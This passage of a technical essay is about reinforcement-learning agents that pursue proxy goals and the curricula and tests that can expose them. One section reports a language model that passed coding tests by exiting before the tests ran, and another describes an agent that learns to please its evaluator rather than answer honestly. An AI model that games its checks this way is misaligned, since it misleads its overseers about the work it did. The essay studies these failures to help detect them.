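World models could widen the range further. A world model is a network that learns from recorded experience to predict what an agent will see after each action, so the agent can train inside its predictions. Mead and colleagues suggest, as future work, using one to generate levels for robots and three-dimensional games, where it is hard to work out which setting affects what the agent sees. But a world model trained only on recordings with the cheese in the corner would have little basis for predicting anything else. It might never show the cheese elsewhere, or might show it there but predict the wrong reward.

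Abdel Sadek and colleagues say a different approach may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. They point to work in which the agent detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation and can ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking.

### Cues that the agent should keep

Varying everything can also destroy information that the agent needs. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) built mazes in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and does not know where the goal is. Green "moss" tiles are more common near the goal and orange "lava" tiles are less common, so a good agent should explore where the moss is dense. They gave each method 512 example levels or let it generate its own.

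Domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL generated levels without regard to the moss and lava pattern. Their agents did poorly on new levels that followed the pattern, and even on the 512 examples. Starting ACCEL from the examples did not fix this, because its edits soon led away from the pattern. The researchers' own method trains a generator on the examples, so that new levels resemble them, and mixes these with the originals. Compared with the next best method, its agents earned 1.2 times the return on new levels and solved three times as many mazes when the mazes were nine times larger.

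We can't decide from regret alone which cues an agent should keep. Suppose the agent sees moss on one side and must choose left or right, with a reward of 1 for finding the goal. In ordinary levels the goal is on the mossy side. A generator that varies everything also makes reversed levels, with the goal on the other side. If the agent follows the moss with probability m, its regret is 1 − m on ordinary levels and m on reversed ones. The larger of the two is smallest at m = ½, so a minimax regret policy ignores the moss. If the goal is always on the mossy side in deployment, this policy finds it half the time, while an agent that followed the moss would find it every time.

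Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem for agents with a limited view allows for this loss. It guarantees a return within ε + g of the best possible, where g is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve in deployment. In the moss example, g = ½ − 0 = ½, so the guarantee is weak even with perfect training.

This conflict does not arise in Cheese in the Corner, because the mouse sees the whole maze and can go straight to the cheese wherever it is. Moving the cheese therefore does not hurt its performance on ordinary levels. Breaking a cue is much safer when the agent can directly observe what the cue would have indicated.

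When the agent cannot tell which levels are reversed, a designer might break the cue in only a small share of them. If the moss is reversed in 1% of levels, an agent that maximizes its average return still follows it and loses only 1% of the reward. But a curriculum that scores levels by regret would select the reversed levels more often, because the agent fails on them, and could raise their share enough to make the moss useless as a cue.

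Training the generator on examples protects both useful cues and proxy goals. If all the examples had the cheese in the corner, the generator would learn to put it there. Garcin and colleagues' method also adds a generated level only if the agent has solved it at least once, which would exclude levels where a proxy goal always fails. In the examples, moss and the corner both predict where the reward is, so someone has to decide which pattern will still hold in deployment.

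### Agents that can recognize generated levels

Even a generator that varies every feature would miss a policy that goes to the cheese whenever the maze looks generated and to the corner in real use. Such a policy has zero regret on every level the generator can make, so adding more variety of the same artificial kind would not expose it. To expose it, the generator would have to produce levels that the policy cannot distinguish from real use.

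This case is hypothetical, but agents' networks do retain information about which level they are in. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, and a simple classifier could then identify the current level from the network's internal activity 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Choosing levels by absolute value loss reduced this to 35%. The experiment did not test whether agents can recognize that a new level is artificial, but it did find level information in their networks even though the reward did not depend on identifying levels.

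## What if the reward on such a level is wrong, or the loss is small?

Generating many distinguishing levels helps only if the reward on those levels favors the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that it does. They note that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples, relies on a similar assumption. They also warn that in practice the reward may be wrong in these unusual cases.

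The designer of the cheese maze might have written the reward as 1 for reaching the top-left square, because the cheese was there in every maze the designer looked at. That reward is correct in those mazes, but when the cheese is somewhere else, it gives the mouse 1 for running to an empty corner. A corner-seeking mouse then has a regret of 0, and a mouse that goes straight to the cheese has a regret close to 1. If the mouse had learned the right goal, a curriculum would select these mazes, and training on them would replace that goal with the wrong one.

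### What a written reward is evidence of

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain why such errors tend to appear in unfamiliar situations. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and makes sure it leads to good behavior in them. The paper's conference abstract gives the example of a reward for driving on clean roads that makes a car drive too fast on snowy ones. The researchers therefore treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer considered.

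They turn this into a formula. The probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Working backward from the written reward gives a probability for each possible true reward. Suppose the training environment contains dirt and grass but no lava. The behavior there is the same whether the true reward for crossing lava is −10, 0 or +10, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava, even if it happens to assign lava a value of 0.

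The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. Another robot sampled possible true rewards, chose a route that did well under the worst of them, and entered the lava less often.

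In a second version, two sensors identified the terrain. They always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. The cautious robot could not tell from the written reward which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it headed for a target that both sensors identified correctly. Likewise, a reward that someone has checked only with the cheese in the corner is equally good evidence for either goal, reaching the cheese or reaching the corner.

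A robot this cautious will avoid anything its designer didn't consider, whether it's lava or a pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a key part of any solution. A follow-up paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), presents a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combines them into one. That could help with a distinguishing level, but only after someone has recognized that the level needs its own reward.

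A curriculum that searches for high-regret levels goes against this argument, because it moves training toward unusual levels, where the written reward is the weakest evidence of what the designer wants, and then treats that reward as exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare distinguishing levels and encourage safe behavior despite that uncertainty.

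### A grader that accepted skipped tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, documents an example from language-model training. A model was trained on programming tasks, and its reward depended on whether its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program exit before all the tests had run, and the grader rewarded this even though the developers wanted working code.

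A curriculum that scored these tasks by regret would have counted them as solved. Suppose a pass earns 1 and the model honestly completes a task in 30% of its attempts. Its regret is 0.7 and its learnability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Once it exits early on every attempt, it always earns 1, so its regret and learnability are both 0. The curriculum would move on to other tasks, although the model now never completes this one.

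Before that, the score could help the exploit spread. Suppose the model has never passed a difficult task, and then exits early once by accident. The task's max-latest score jumps from 0 to nearly 1, and the curriculum replays the task. Only the exploit has ever earned the model a reward there, so the extra training reinforces it. One lucky success can help a corner-seeking mouse learn to seek the cheese in the same way, but here the rewarded behavior is the wrong one. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees good performance only by the reward as written.

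### When the wrong goal costs almost nothing

A correct reward can also fail to reveal a proxy goal if pursuing that goal reduces the reward very little. Suppose a mouse values both the corner and the cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse has to visit the corner first to get both. In a maze where the cheese is 20 steps away, the detour delays the mouse by another 20 steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate the best possible return as γ^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest path to the cheese. With their discount factor of 0.999:

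- The direct route earns 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.981.
- The route through the corner earns 0.999³⁹ ≈ 0.962.
- The regret is about 0.019, or 2% of the best possible return.

The mouse visits an empty corner in every maze where it has time to, but the exact regret is still nearly zero. Its success rate is 100%, so learnability is zero.

The percentage lost depends on the length of the delay and the discount factor, but not on how far away the cheese was to begin with.

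| Discount factor | Loss from a 20-step delay | Loss from a 60-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18% | 45% |
| 0.995 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 6% |

A designer could make detours more visible by lowering the discount factor, but this would make other failures harder to see. With a discount factor of 0.99, cheese 100 steps away is worth about 0.37, so a mouse that ignores it completely has a regret of about 0.37. At 0.999, the same failure has a regret of about 0.91.

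A maze with a regret of 0.019 can also rank below mazes where the mouse makes ordinary mistakes. If the mouse gets lost in one out of 40 attempts at another maze, its average regret there is about 0.025, which is higher than in the detour maze. The curriculum would therefore not select the detour maze often until the mouse was more than 98% reliable in almost all the other mazes. Even then, noise in the estimates could easily hide such a small difference.

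### Is a small loss a small harm?

If the reward measures what the designer cares about and the mouse always gets at least 98% of the possible return, the designer loses at most 2%, so one could argue that none of this matters. Theorem 2 gives a guarantee of this form, and the mouse that takes the detour meets it with a tolerance of 0.02.

The reply works as long as the loss stays small in every situation the agent will meet. But a preference that reduces reward only slightly on one level can reduce it much more on another. In Keys and Chests, each chest is worth γ^(s−1) if the mouse opens it at step s, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. Suppose the mouse spends 30 steps collecting keys it doesn't need.

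| Steps at which the best policy opens three chests | Steps after a 30-step delay | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 | 50, 70, 90 | 3% |
| 40, 80, 110 | 70, 110, and never | 34% |

The mouse has the same preference for keys in both levels and spends the same amount of time on them, but in the second level it runs out of time before reaching the last chest. If a curriculum includes only levels like the first, the scores don't show that the same preference can cause a larger loss.

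*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that states this argument formally. Two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in all training situations, but in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly by the first. If the training process may produce any capable agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal and fails in that other situation. The lemma shows that such an agent is possible, not that it is likely. It also requires the two goals to agree exactly in training, but a loss too small for training to correct has much the same effect.

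Abdel Sadek and colleagues concentrate on levels with larger losses because, as they note from earlier work, optimizing the wrong goal often drives the true return arbitrarily low. That is a good reason to study large losses, and also a reason not to assume that a 2% loss in training will stay at 2% when the agent has more time, more options or different obstacles.

The reply also assumes that the reward covers everything the designer cares about. In the cheese maze, the reward measures the detour only as lost time. If the route to the corner crossed something fragile that the designer forgot to include in the reward, the regret would still be 2%, however much damage the mouse did.

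### Levels that no policy can improve on

A curriculum can miss larger losses as well as small ones. If the generator also makes levels where high regret is unavoidable, the curriculum may select those instead of levels where the mouse ignores the cheese completely, because regret is lower there.

Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes. The agent stands at the junction and has to go left or right. The goal is at the left end in one maze and at the right end in the other, but the agent can't see it, so the mazes look identical. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the other end.

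A wrong turn therefore gives a regret of 2. As with the moss in the previous section, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing at random, which gives it a regret of 1 in both mazes. This remaining regret is irreducible because it comes from what the agent can't see. If a share q of the T-mazes have the goal on the left, the lowest possible average regret is the smaller of 2q and 2(1 − q). An adversary that maximizes this lowest average regret therefore uses the two mazes equally often.

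Hidden information doesn't always cause irreducible regret. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), there is none if one action is optimal in every situation the agent might be in. The T-mazes cause irreducible regret because they require opposite actions in different situations.

Now suppose the generator also makes cheese mazes, in which the mouse can see everything and the cheese is worth at most 0.9. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of up to 0.9 when the cheese is elsewhere. If it goes left or right at random in the T-mazes, its regret there is 1. Its worst-case regret over all levels is therefore 1, the lowest any policy can achieve. So this mouse has a minimax regret policy, even though it pursues the wrong goal in every cheese maze.

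We can't rely on training to correct it, because at equilibrium the adversary picks only the two T-mazes and never a cheese maze. Beukman and colleagues call this stalled learning "regret stagnation."

The ε + g guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, from the previous section, still limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one in deployment. A policy within ε of minimax regret has an average regret in deployment of at most ε plus the lowest achievable worst-case regret. Subtracting the average regret that no policy can avoid gives the limit of ε + g. If deployment contains only cheese mazes, the unavoidable part is 0 and the lowest worst-case regret is 1, so g is 1 and the mouse may fall short by up to 1 + ε. Since no cheese maze is worth more than 0.9, the theorem allows the mouse to miss the cheese every time.

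*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of why regret can be a poor guide to what an agent can still learn. If returns range from 0 to 1 but the agent can't get above 0.7 on some level, its regret there never drops below 0.3. The paper describes learnability as a prominent alternative, but learnability doesn't solve the problem in the T-mazes. An agent that goes left or right at random succeeds half the time, which gives both mazes the highest possible learnability, 0.25.

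Their own method makes the adversary spread its choices over more levels by having it maximize the average score plus α times the entropy, a measure of how evenly it chooses. For fixed scores, this gives each level a weight proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 0.1, a T-maze with a regret of 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of a cheese maze with a regret of 0.9, but about 18,000 times the weight of a maze where the mouse loses 0.02 through a detour. The method therefore keeps large failures in training but does little for small ones. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments. Beukman and colleagues agree that stronger entropy regularization could help, but argue that the core limitation remains when regret doesn't reflect what the agent can learn.

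### How ReMiDi continues after stagnation

Beukman and colleagues developed an algorithm called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, to continue training where ordinary minimax regret stops. It works in rounds:

1. The agent and adversary train as usual until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The algorithm sets aside the levels that the adversary was choosing. It also fixes the agent's behavior after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
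3. A new adversary looks for high regret among the remaining levels. The agent may change its behavior only in situations that could not have arisen on the levels already set aside.
4. The process repeats until it has covered all levels.

The researchers proved that each round preserves the minimax regret guarantee and leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged. The highest regret on the remaining levels falls or stays the same. In the example, the first round would handle the T-mazes and the second the cheese mazes. The corner-seeking mouse would then have the highest regret of any mouse on mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so training would finally push it to change.

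The restriction in step 3 leaves earlier behavior alone, which keeps ReMiDi from undoing a good plan. Minimizing worst-case regret again in each new situation could undo one, as Beukman and colleagues show with a $100 bet on which of two levels the agent is in. The agent first sees a signal that is correct 99% of the time. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average in either level, so its regret is $2. But if it minimizes worst-case regret only after seeing the signal, it treats both levels as still possible and ignores how likely each one is. It then bets at random, and its regret rises to $100.

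Their experiments compared ReMiDi with robust PLR, using exact regret or a close substitute as the score. In one, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes. PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a separate test set of ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on to the ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set. In another experiment, half of the levels replaced the agent's observations with zeros. PLR trained almost entirely on those levels and still solved many of the test mazes, but ReMiDi did better.

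The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent sees which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 or −1. In others it has to guess, and the reward is 10 or −10. Random guessing has an irreducible regret of about 19.7, while an agent that always pulls the wrong lever when it can see the answer has a regret of only 2. PLR and ReMiDi both learned minimax regret policies and guessed equally well. PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed when the answer was visible, but ReMiDi chose correctly whenever it could see the answer.

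ReMiDi also did better with four simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk, and in others it received a large reward or penalty for an action whose correct value it could not observe. On the walking task, the ant-like robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR, and the two-legged walker scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with PLR.

The researchers designed these tasks to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because an agent can often do well on all levels of a benchmark, and partly because current methods measure regret imperfectly. But an imperfect estimate does not always help. After one correct guess in a T-maze, the highest return so far is 1 and the average return is 0, so max-latest gives the maze a score of 1, the same as exact regret.

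ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur on the earlier levels. The researchers could compute this exactly because their environments were deterministic. For less predictable environments, they suggest training a model to estimate it. The theory requires each round to reach equilibrium, which may not happen in practice. The researchers therefore ran each round for a fixed length of time and used between two and four rounds.

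They did not test ReMiDi on proxy goals. In theory, it would remove even the 20-step detour, because a mouse that can see the whole maze can reach zero regret on every cheese maze in the second round. But the round might end while larger mistakes still ranked above the detour. And if the reward is given for reaching an empty corner, further rounds only make the mouse better at getting there.

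## What can be measured once someone has guessed the proxy goal?

All the scores so far measure how well the agent does by the true reward. A designer who suspects a particular proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", can measure directly how well the agent does by that goal. They might suspect it from watching the mouse, or from knowing that the cheese was nearly always in one place.

The guess can also come from reading the policy. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a small grid world where the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The policy is a decision tree, a series of if-then tests, and reading it was enough to see that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Test levels with the goal and lava in other places confirmed this. Most policies are neural networks with too many numbers to read this way, so researchers usually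 have to test the guess through behavior.

### Scoring the agent by the suspected goal

The proxy return Ṽ from the two theorems is easy to measure once someone has named the proxy goal. The program runs the current policy and adds up a second reward that is not used in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with their trained agents. In Cheese in the Corner, the second reward was 1 the first time the mouse reached the corner, and in Cheese on a Dish, it was 1 for reaching the dish.

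They needed this measurement because a low true return on distinguishing levels has several possible explanations.

| Mouse | True return, ordinary levels | True return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | High | High | Low |
| Seeks the corner | High | Low | High |
| Gets lost when the cheese is somewhere new | High | Low | Low |
| Never learned to navigate | Low | Low | Low |

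In the two cheese worlds, proxy return was high in the settings where true return was low, so the failing mice were mostly running to the corner or the dish rather than getting lost.

Pursuit of the proxy goal was harder to measure in Keys and Chests, because a mouse with the right goal also needs keys. The researchers reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has some it can't use. This is weaker evidence than a visit to an empty corner, since the spare keys may lie on the mouse's route.

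Counting the mouse's corner visits on 256 levels for 512 steps each takes about 131,000 steps, less than 0.1% of a 200-million-step training run. If a curriculum already runs the mouse on each level to score the level, counting corner visits would add almost no compute.

The researchers used proxy return only to diagnose trained agents, but a curriculum could also use it to flag levels where the proxy return is high and the true return is low. This would fix the main weakness of the practical scores, most of which fall to zero or below when the agent never succeeds. A mouse that always runs to the corner would trigger the flag on its first attempt.

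The flag would also exclude most unsolvable mazes. If the cheese is in the corner and walls cut it off, the mouse can't reach the corner either, so its proxy return is zero. The false alarms are mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and out of reach, and only about 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing generator are like this. Roughly 13 of every 14 flagged mazes would be solvable, compared with only 1 in 41 in the earlier example of a curriculum that favored never-solved mazes. The flag would still miss mazes where the corner is walled off, because the mouse can't earn proxy return there.

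Proxy return can also reveal a wrong goal that barely reduces true return. The mouse that visits the corner before collecting the cheese has a regret of only 0.019, so its true return is close to optimal. But in a maze where the corner is out of the way, its proxy return is above 0.96, while a cheese-seeking mouse's is 0. To use this difference, the designer needs to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, for example from a shortest-path program or an agent trained only on distinguishing levels.

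### Moving one object

Two random test mazes differ in their walls, starting squares and distances, so it is hard to tell why a mouse succeeds in one and fails in the other. Matched levels differ in only one feature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their mice on 122 matched copies of one maze, moving only the cheese. They ran each mouse for 512 steps per copy, or about 62,000 steps per mouse, and made a heatmap by coloring each cheese position by the average return.

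The mouse gets a return of at least 0.88 whenever it reaches the cheese, so a return near zero on a square means that the mouse usually missed the cheese there, not that it took a long route. Even some mice trained with the better methods had squares like this.

The heatmaps plot true return, so they don't show where the mouse went when it missed the cheese. A second map, of corner visits on the same 122 levels, would help explain those misses. If the mouse goes to the corner whenever the cheese is in a blind spot, it still has some of the old goal. If it wanders or gets stuck, it more likely lacks a skill. The heatmaps also cover only one wall layout and the first of eight training runs for each setting, so they show that blind spots exist but not how common they are.

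Matched levels help when the generator rarely or never makes distinguishing levels, because a designer can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one by moving the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, though, a designer who can do this for testing might as well do it for training, as the success of the unrestricted editor showed.

Testing first makes more sense when changing the training levels takes a lot of resources or could do harm. In the mazes with moss, for example, a generator that varied everything destroyed a cue the agent needed. A few matched levels can show whether an agent relies on a feature before anyone decides whether to break the link between that feature and the reward.

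### Offering two objects

A preference test puts two objects in the same level and records which one the agent reaches first. Brown and Young ran these tests on a large scale with their shape-seeking agents. Some of the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

They then tested 298 agents on 24 objects, made from four colors and six shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or after 200 steps.

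The earlier finding that one score per object predicts about 90% of held-out choices (89.73%) comes from these tests. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and checked them on the rest, leaving out near-ties. The figure therefore measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its other choices, not how well training predicts them.

Such consistency could save a lot of testing. The full test takes 27,600 episodes per agent, or up to 5.5 million steps, compared with 3 million steps for each training stage. If a score based on some pairs predicts the results for most of the others, a designer can test a sample and concentrate on the objects that matter most.

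The tests also helped show which guesses to try first. Crosses attracted agents more strongly than any other shape or color, and black, the color of the maze walls, attracted them least. But how strongly a feature attracts an agent depends on the feature it is paired with. An agent trained to reach a red cross later favored crosses over red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond favored red objects over diamonds.

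The candidate proxy goals should also include goals from earlier in training. One agent that learned to reach a blue diamond, and later a cross, kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. A designer who looked only at the latest stage of training would have had no reason to test for either preference.

A preference test doesn't use the true reward, so it can reveal a wrong goal even when the reward on a level is missing or mistaken. However, someone has to decide which choice is right. For example, an agent trained only on red diamonds has no correct answer when it must choose between a red cross and a blue diamond.

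### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They call the method latent policy gradients. It works as follows:

1. Ten numbers determine how much the simulated agent values each color and shape. The value of an object is the value of its color plus the value of its shape.
2. If two objects have values v₁ and v₂, the agent chooses the first over the second with probability 1 / (1 + exp(v₂ − v₁)).
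3. Training on a goal changes the ten numbers until the value of the goal object reaches about 1.43. This also raises or lowers the values of other colors and shapes, by amounts that the researchers fitted to their data.
4. A second training stage starts from the numbers that the first stage produced, so earlier preferences can persist.

The model has 57 fitted parameters, which all the agents share. Once fitted to the full data set, it predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases. When the researchers removed the outcome of reaching neither object and rescaled the rest, the figure was 79.03%.

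These two figures come from the same agents used for fitting. In a test on held-out training histories, the prediction error was 0.153, almost the same as in the full fit and well below the 0.368 from assigning equal probability to every outcome. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two stages, although less accurately.

Such predictions could help a curriculum designer choose which distractor to put next to the goal. With the published parameters, the model predicts that an agent trained on a red diamond will choose a red plus sign over the diamond about 28% of the time, and a red cross about 19% of the time. A designer who knew only that crosses are the most attractive shape would probably have picked the red cross. The predicted rate is higher for the plus sign because training on diamonds raises the value of plus signs and lowers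 the value of crosses.

Brown and Young did not use their predictions to choose levels, so it is unknown whether doing so would correct a wrong goal faster than adding distractors at random. Fitting the model took hundreds of trained agents, which would be worthwhile only if the results carried over to many later training runs. The agents all used the same network design and training algorithm, with one random seed for each training history. The model can predict only preferences for the features it includes. It has no term for location, so it could not have predicted that a mouse would learn to go to the corner.

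### Checks written as code

A designer can also turn a guess into a rule that a program checks after each run. *DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to direct a curriculum for an agent that works as a courier in a simulated city. The agent is a model that processes text and images, and it has to choose orders, find its way and manage its energy and money over a whole shift.

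The researchers had noticed three common failures: breaking traffic rules, not finding a way around blocked streets, and coordinating several orders poorly. For each failure, they wrote 16 fixed tests, each with three yes-or-no conditions. In a traffic test, the courier must cross a particular intersection, run no red lights, and reach its destination. Without the first condition, a courier could get full marks by avoiding the intersection.

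The curriculum updates after every 200 training shifts:

1. The program runs all 48 tests and computes the average score p for each skill.
2. It multiplies the skill's previous weight by 0.8 and adds 0.2 × (1 − p).
3. It divides the targeted practice among the skills in proportion to weight + 0.05.
4. Targeted practice makes up 70% of the next training shifts, and the other 30% come from the ordinary generator. A solver rejects any shift that has no safe and profitable solution.

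At the start, the weight is 1 − p. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the skills get 13%, 39% and 48% of the targeted practice.

With the same number of training shifts, this curriculum produced 18% more income than uniform sampling. It produced 10% more than a version that kept the initial targets throughout and 14% more than one that targeted the skills at random. A full run needed 624 tests of up to 20 turns and 2,400 training shifts of up to 60 turns, so testing raised the maximum number of turns by about 9%.

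This design avoids two problems with level scores. The curriculum reserves a share of training for levels that target a known weakness, so they don't have to outrank the other levels in the buffer. The solver also separates impossible levels from solvable levels that the agent has never solved.

The checks can also measure behavior that the main reward barely covers. When Kang and colleagues trained the courier on earnings alone, its income rose by 38%, but it still averaged 1.8 red-light violations and 2.8 collisions per shift. Adding penalties for both cut violations by 62% and collisions by 54%, and income rose by a further 14%.

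The three checks target weak skills, and nobody has tested this curriculum on a proxy goal. A similar check for the mouse would use fixed mazes with the cheese away from the corner and test whether the mouse reaches the cheese without first detouring to the corner. If the proxy goal appeared late, the smoothing in step 2 would make the curriculum slow to react. If the mouse had passed every test until then, the weight would rise from 0 to only 0.2 after the first update and 0.67 after the fifth.

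### When the real proxy is not on the list

These methods can test only the guesses that someone has made. If the mouse rarely visits the corner, that rules out "go to the corner" but not "go to the nearest dead end".

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a case in the video game Pong where the obvious guess was wrong. Earlier researchers had found that trained agents work out where the ball is from the computer opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moved made the agents play worse. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agents were watching the ball.

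Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 such variations across more than 33 Atari games. They tested agents on 17 of these games, and every type did significantly worse on the variations overall. Most of the changes make the game simpler, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. Testing many simple changes can therefore reveal that an agent relies on something nobody suspected. But a lower score doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goal. The Pong agent may still be trying to return the ball but using an unreliable cue to find it.

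### When several goals fit the same behavior

A high proxy return does not prove that the designer has guessed the right proxy. A mouse that ends up in the top-left corner might be pursuing that corner, or it might just move up and left whenever it can. Both would give the same proxy return in many mazes, but the mouse's behavior could differ in a maze where the route to the corner first goes down and to the right.

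*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) offers a way to choose levels that separate such candidate goals. The method was designed to learn a human expert's goal from demonstrations. It assigns each candidate goal a probability, then searches for a level where even the policy that best compromises between them has high expected regret.

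Suppose "reach the cheese" and "reach the dish" are equally likely, reaching either object ends the episode, and there is no discounting. The levels then score as follows:

- If the cheese is on the dish, one route satisfies both goals, so the score is 0.
- If they are apart and both reachable, any choice fails one of the goals, so the score is 0.5.
- If they are apart and the cheese is walled off, going to the dish satisfies one goal and costs nothing under the other, so the score is 0.

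This score selects the useful level without needing a lucky success, and it doesn't select the one where the cheese is out of reach. In one of the researchers' examples, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in a single maze would reveal only the nearest goal. With three mazes chosen one after another, the method identified all three goals and most of the lava.

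A designer could use the same method on a trained agent by treating the agent as the expert. This assumes that the agent pursues one of the candidate goals reasonably well. It also requires working out good behavior for many possible goals on each level. The most direct way of doing this is complex, so Kleine Buening and colleagues limit it to simple problems.

Guessing the proxy goal correctly is not always enough to build a test for it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent trained to answer questions honestly, based on an evaluator's judgments of its answers. The agent may instead learn to predict what the evaluator would accept, even if every judgment in training was correct. To tell the two goals apart, a designer needs a question that the evaluator would get wrong and some other way to know the right answer.

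### Whether the preference matters in use

A test can also reveal a preference that never causes trouble. Brown and Young's tests included green objects and two shapes that were never goals in training. If an agent prefers green rings to blue circles but will never encounter either, correcting that preference wastes training and might disturb something useful.

How often the agent will face a choice roughly limits the harm a wrong preference can do. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the preference affects only one deployment level in 1,000, it lowers the average return by at most 0.001. A designer could therefore prioritize guesses that involve common choices or large losses. But this limit covers only harm that the reward measures, and the designer has to know what deployment will look like. The frequency of a choice in training is a poor substitute, because the cheese was almost always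 in the corner during training and the agent rarely had to choose between them.

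## What can be measured when nobody has guessed the proxy goal?

A designer with no guess about the proxy goal can still look for levels where two equally successful policies act differently, or where the agent encounters things it has never seen before. Examining the agent's network can also give the designer reason to suspect a proxy goal before finding any unusual level.

### Policies that disagree

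The idea of using disagreement comes from supervised learning. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a program that looks only at the background gets every photo right. A photo of a cow in the desert would show which rule the program has learned, but the training set has none.

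Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. It trains one network with two or more outputs, or heads. Every head must label the training photos correctly. On a second set of photos, which have no labels, training pushes the heads toward statistical independence, so that one head's answers give no information about another's.
2. It finds the unlabeled photos on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

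Training aims for independence because a head could produce different answers without learning a different rule. It could use the background, like the other head, and give the opposite answer on the second set. Similarly, a mouse could run to the corner in ordinary mazes and away from it in all others. It would then behave differently from a corner-seeking mouse without having learned anything about cheese.

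Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photos in which waterbirds always appeared over water during training and landbirds always over land. With two heads, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Requesting labels to choose between those two networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to classify by background.

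A curriculum could score levels in a similar way. It would train two policies to earn full reward on known levels, push them to differ on other levels, and then prefer the levels where they act differently. A simple measure for one square of a maze is

disagreement = ½ Σ |π_A(move) − π_B(move)|,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. It is 0 if the two policies choose each move with the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same move. Suppose the corner is to the left of a junction and the cheese is straight up. Policy A seeks the corner and goes left with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1. Policy B seeks the cheese and has these probabilities reversed. Their disagreement is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. If the cheese is in the corner, both go left with probability 0.9, and the disagreement is 0.

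The table compares this with the two-agent regret that PAIRED uses. On ordinary levels, the cheese now lies on a dish in the corner, so a policy that seeks the cheese, the dish or the corner gets full reward.

| What A and B seek | Maze | Difference in return | Do they act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, cheese | Ordinary | 0 | No |
| Corner, cheese | Cheese elsewhere | 1 | Yes |
| Corner, dish | Cheese, dish and corner all apart | 0 | Yes |
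| Corner, cheese | Cheese elsewhere, behind walls | 0 | Probably |
| Corner, corner | Cheese elsewhere | 0 | No |

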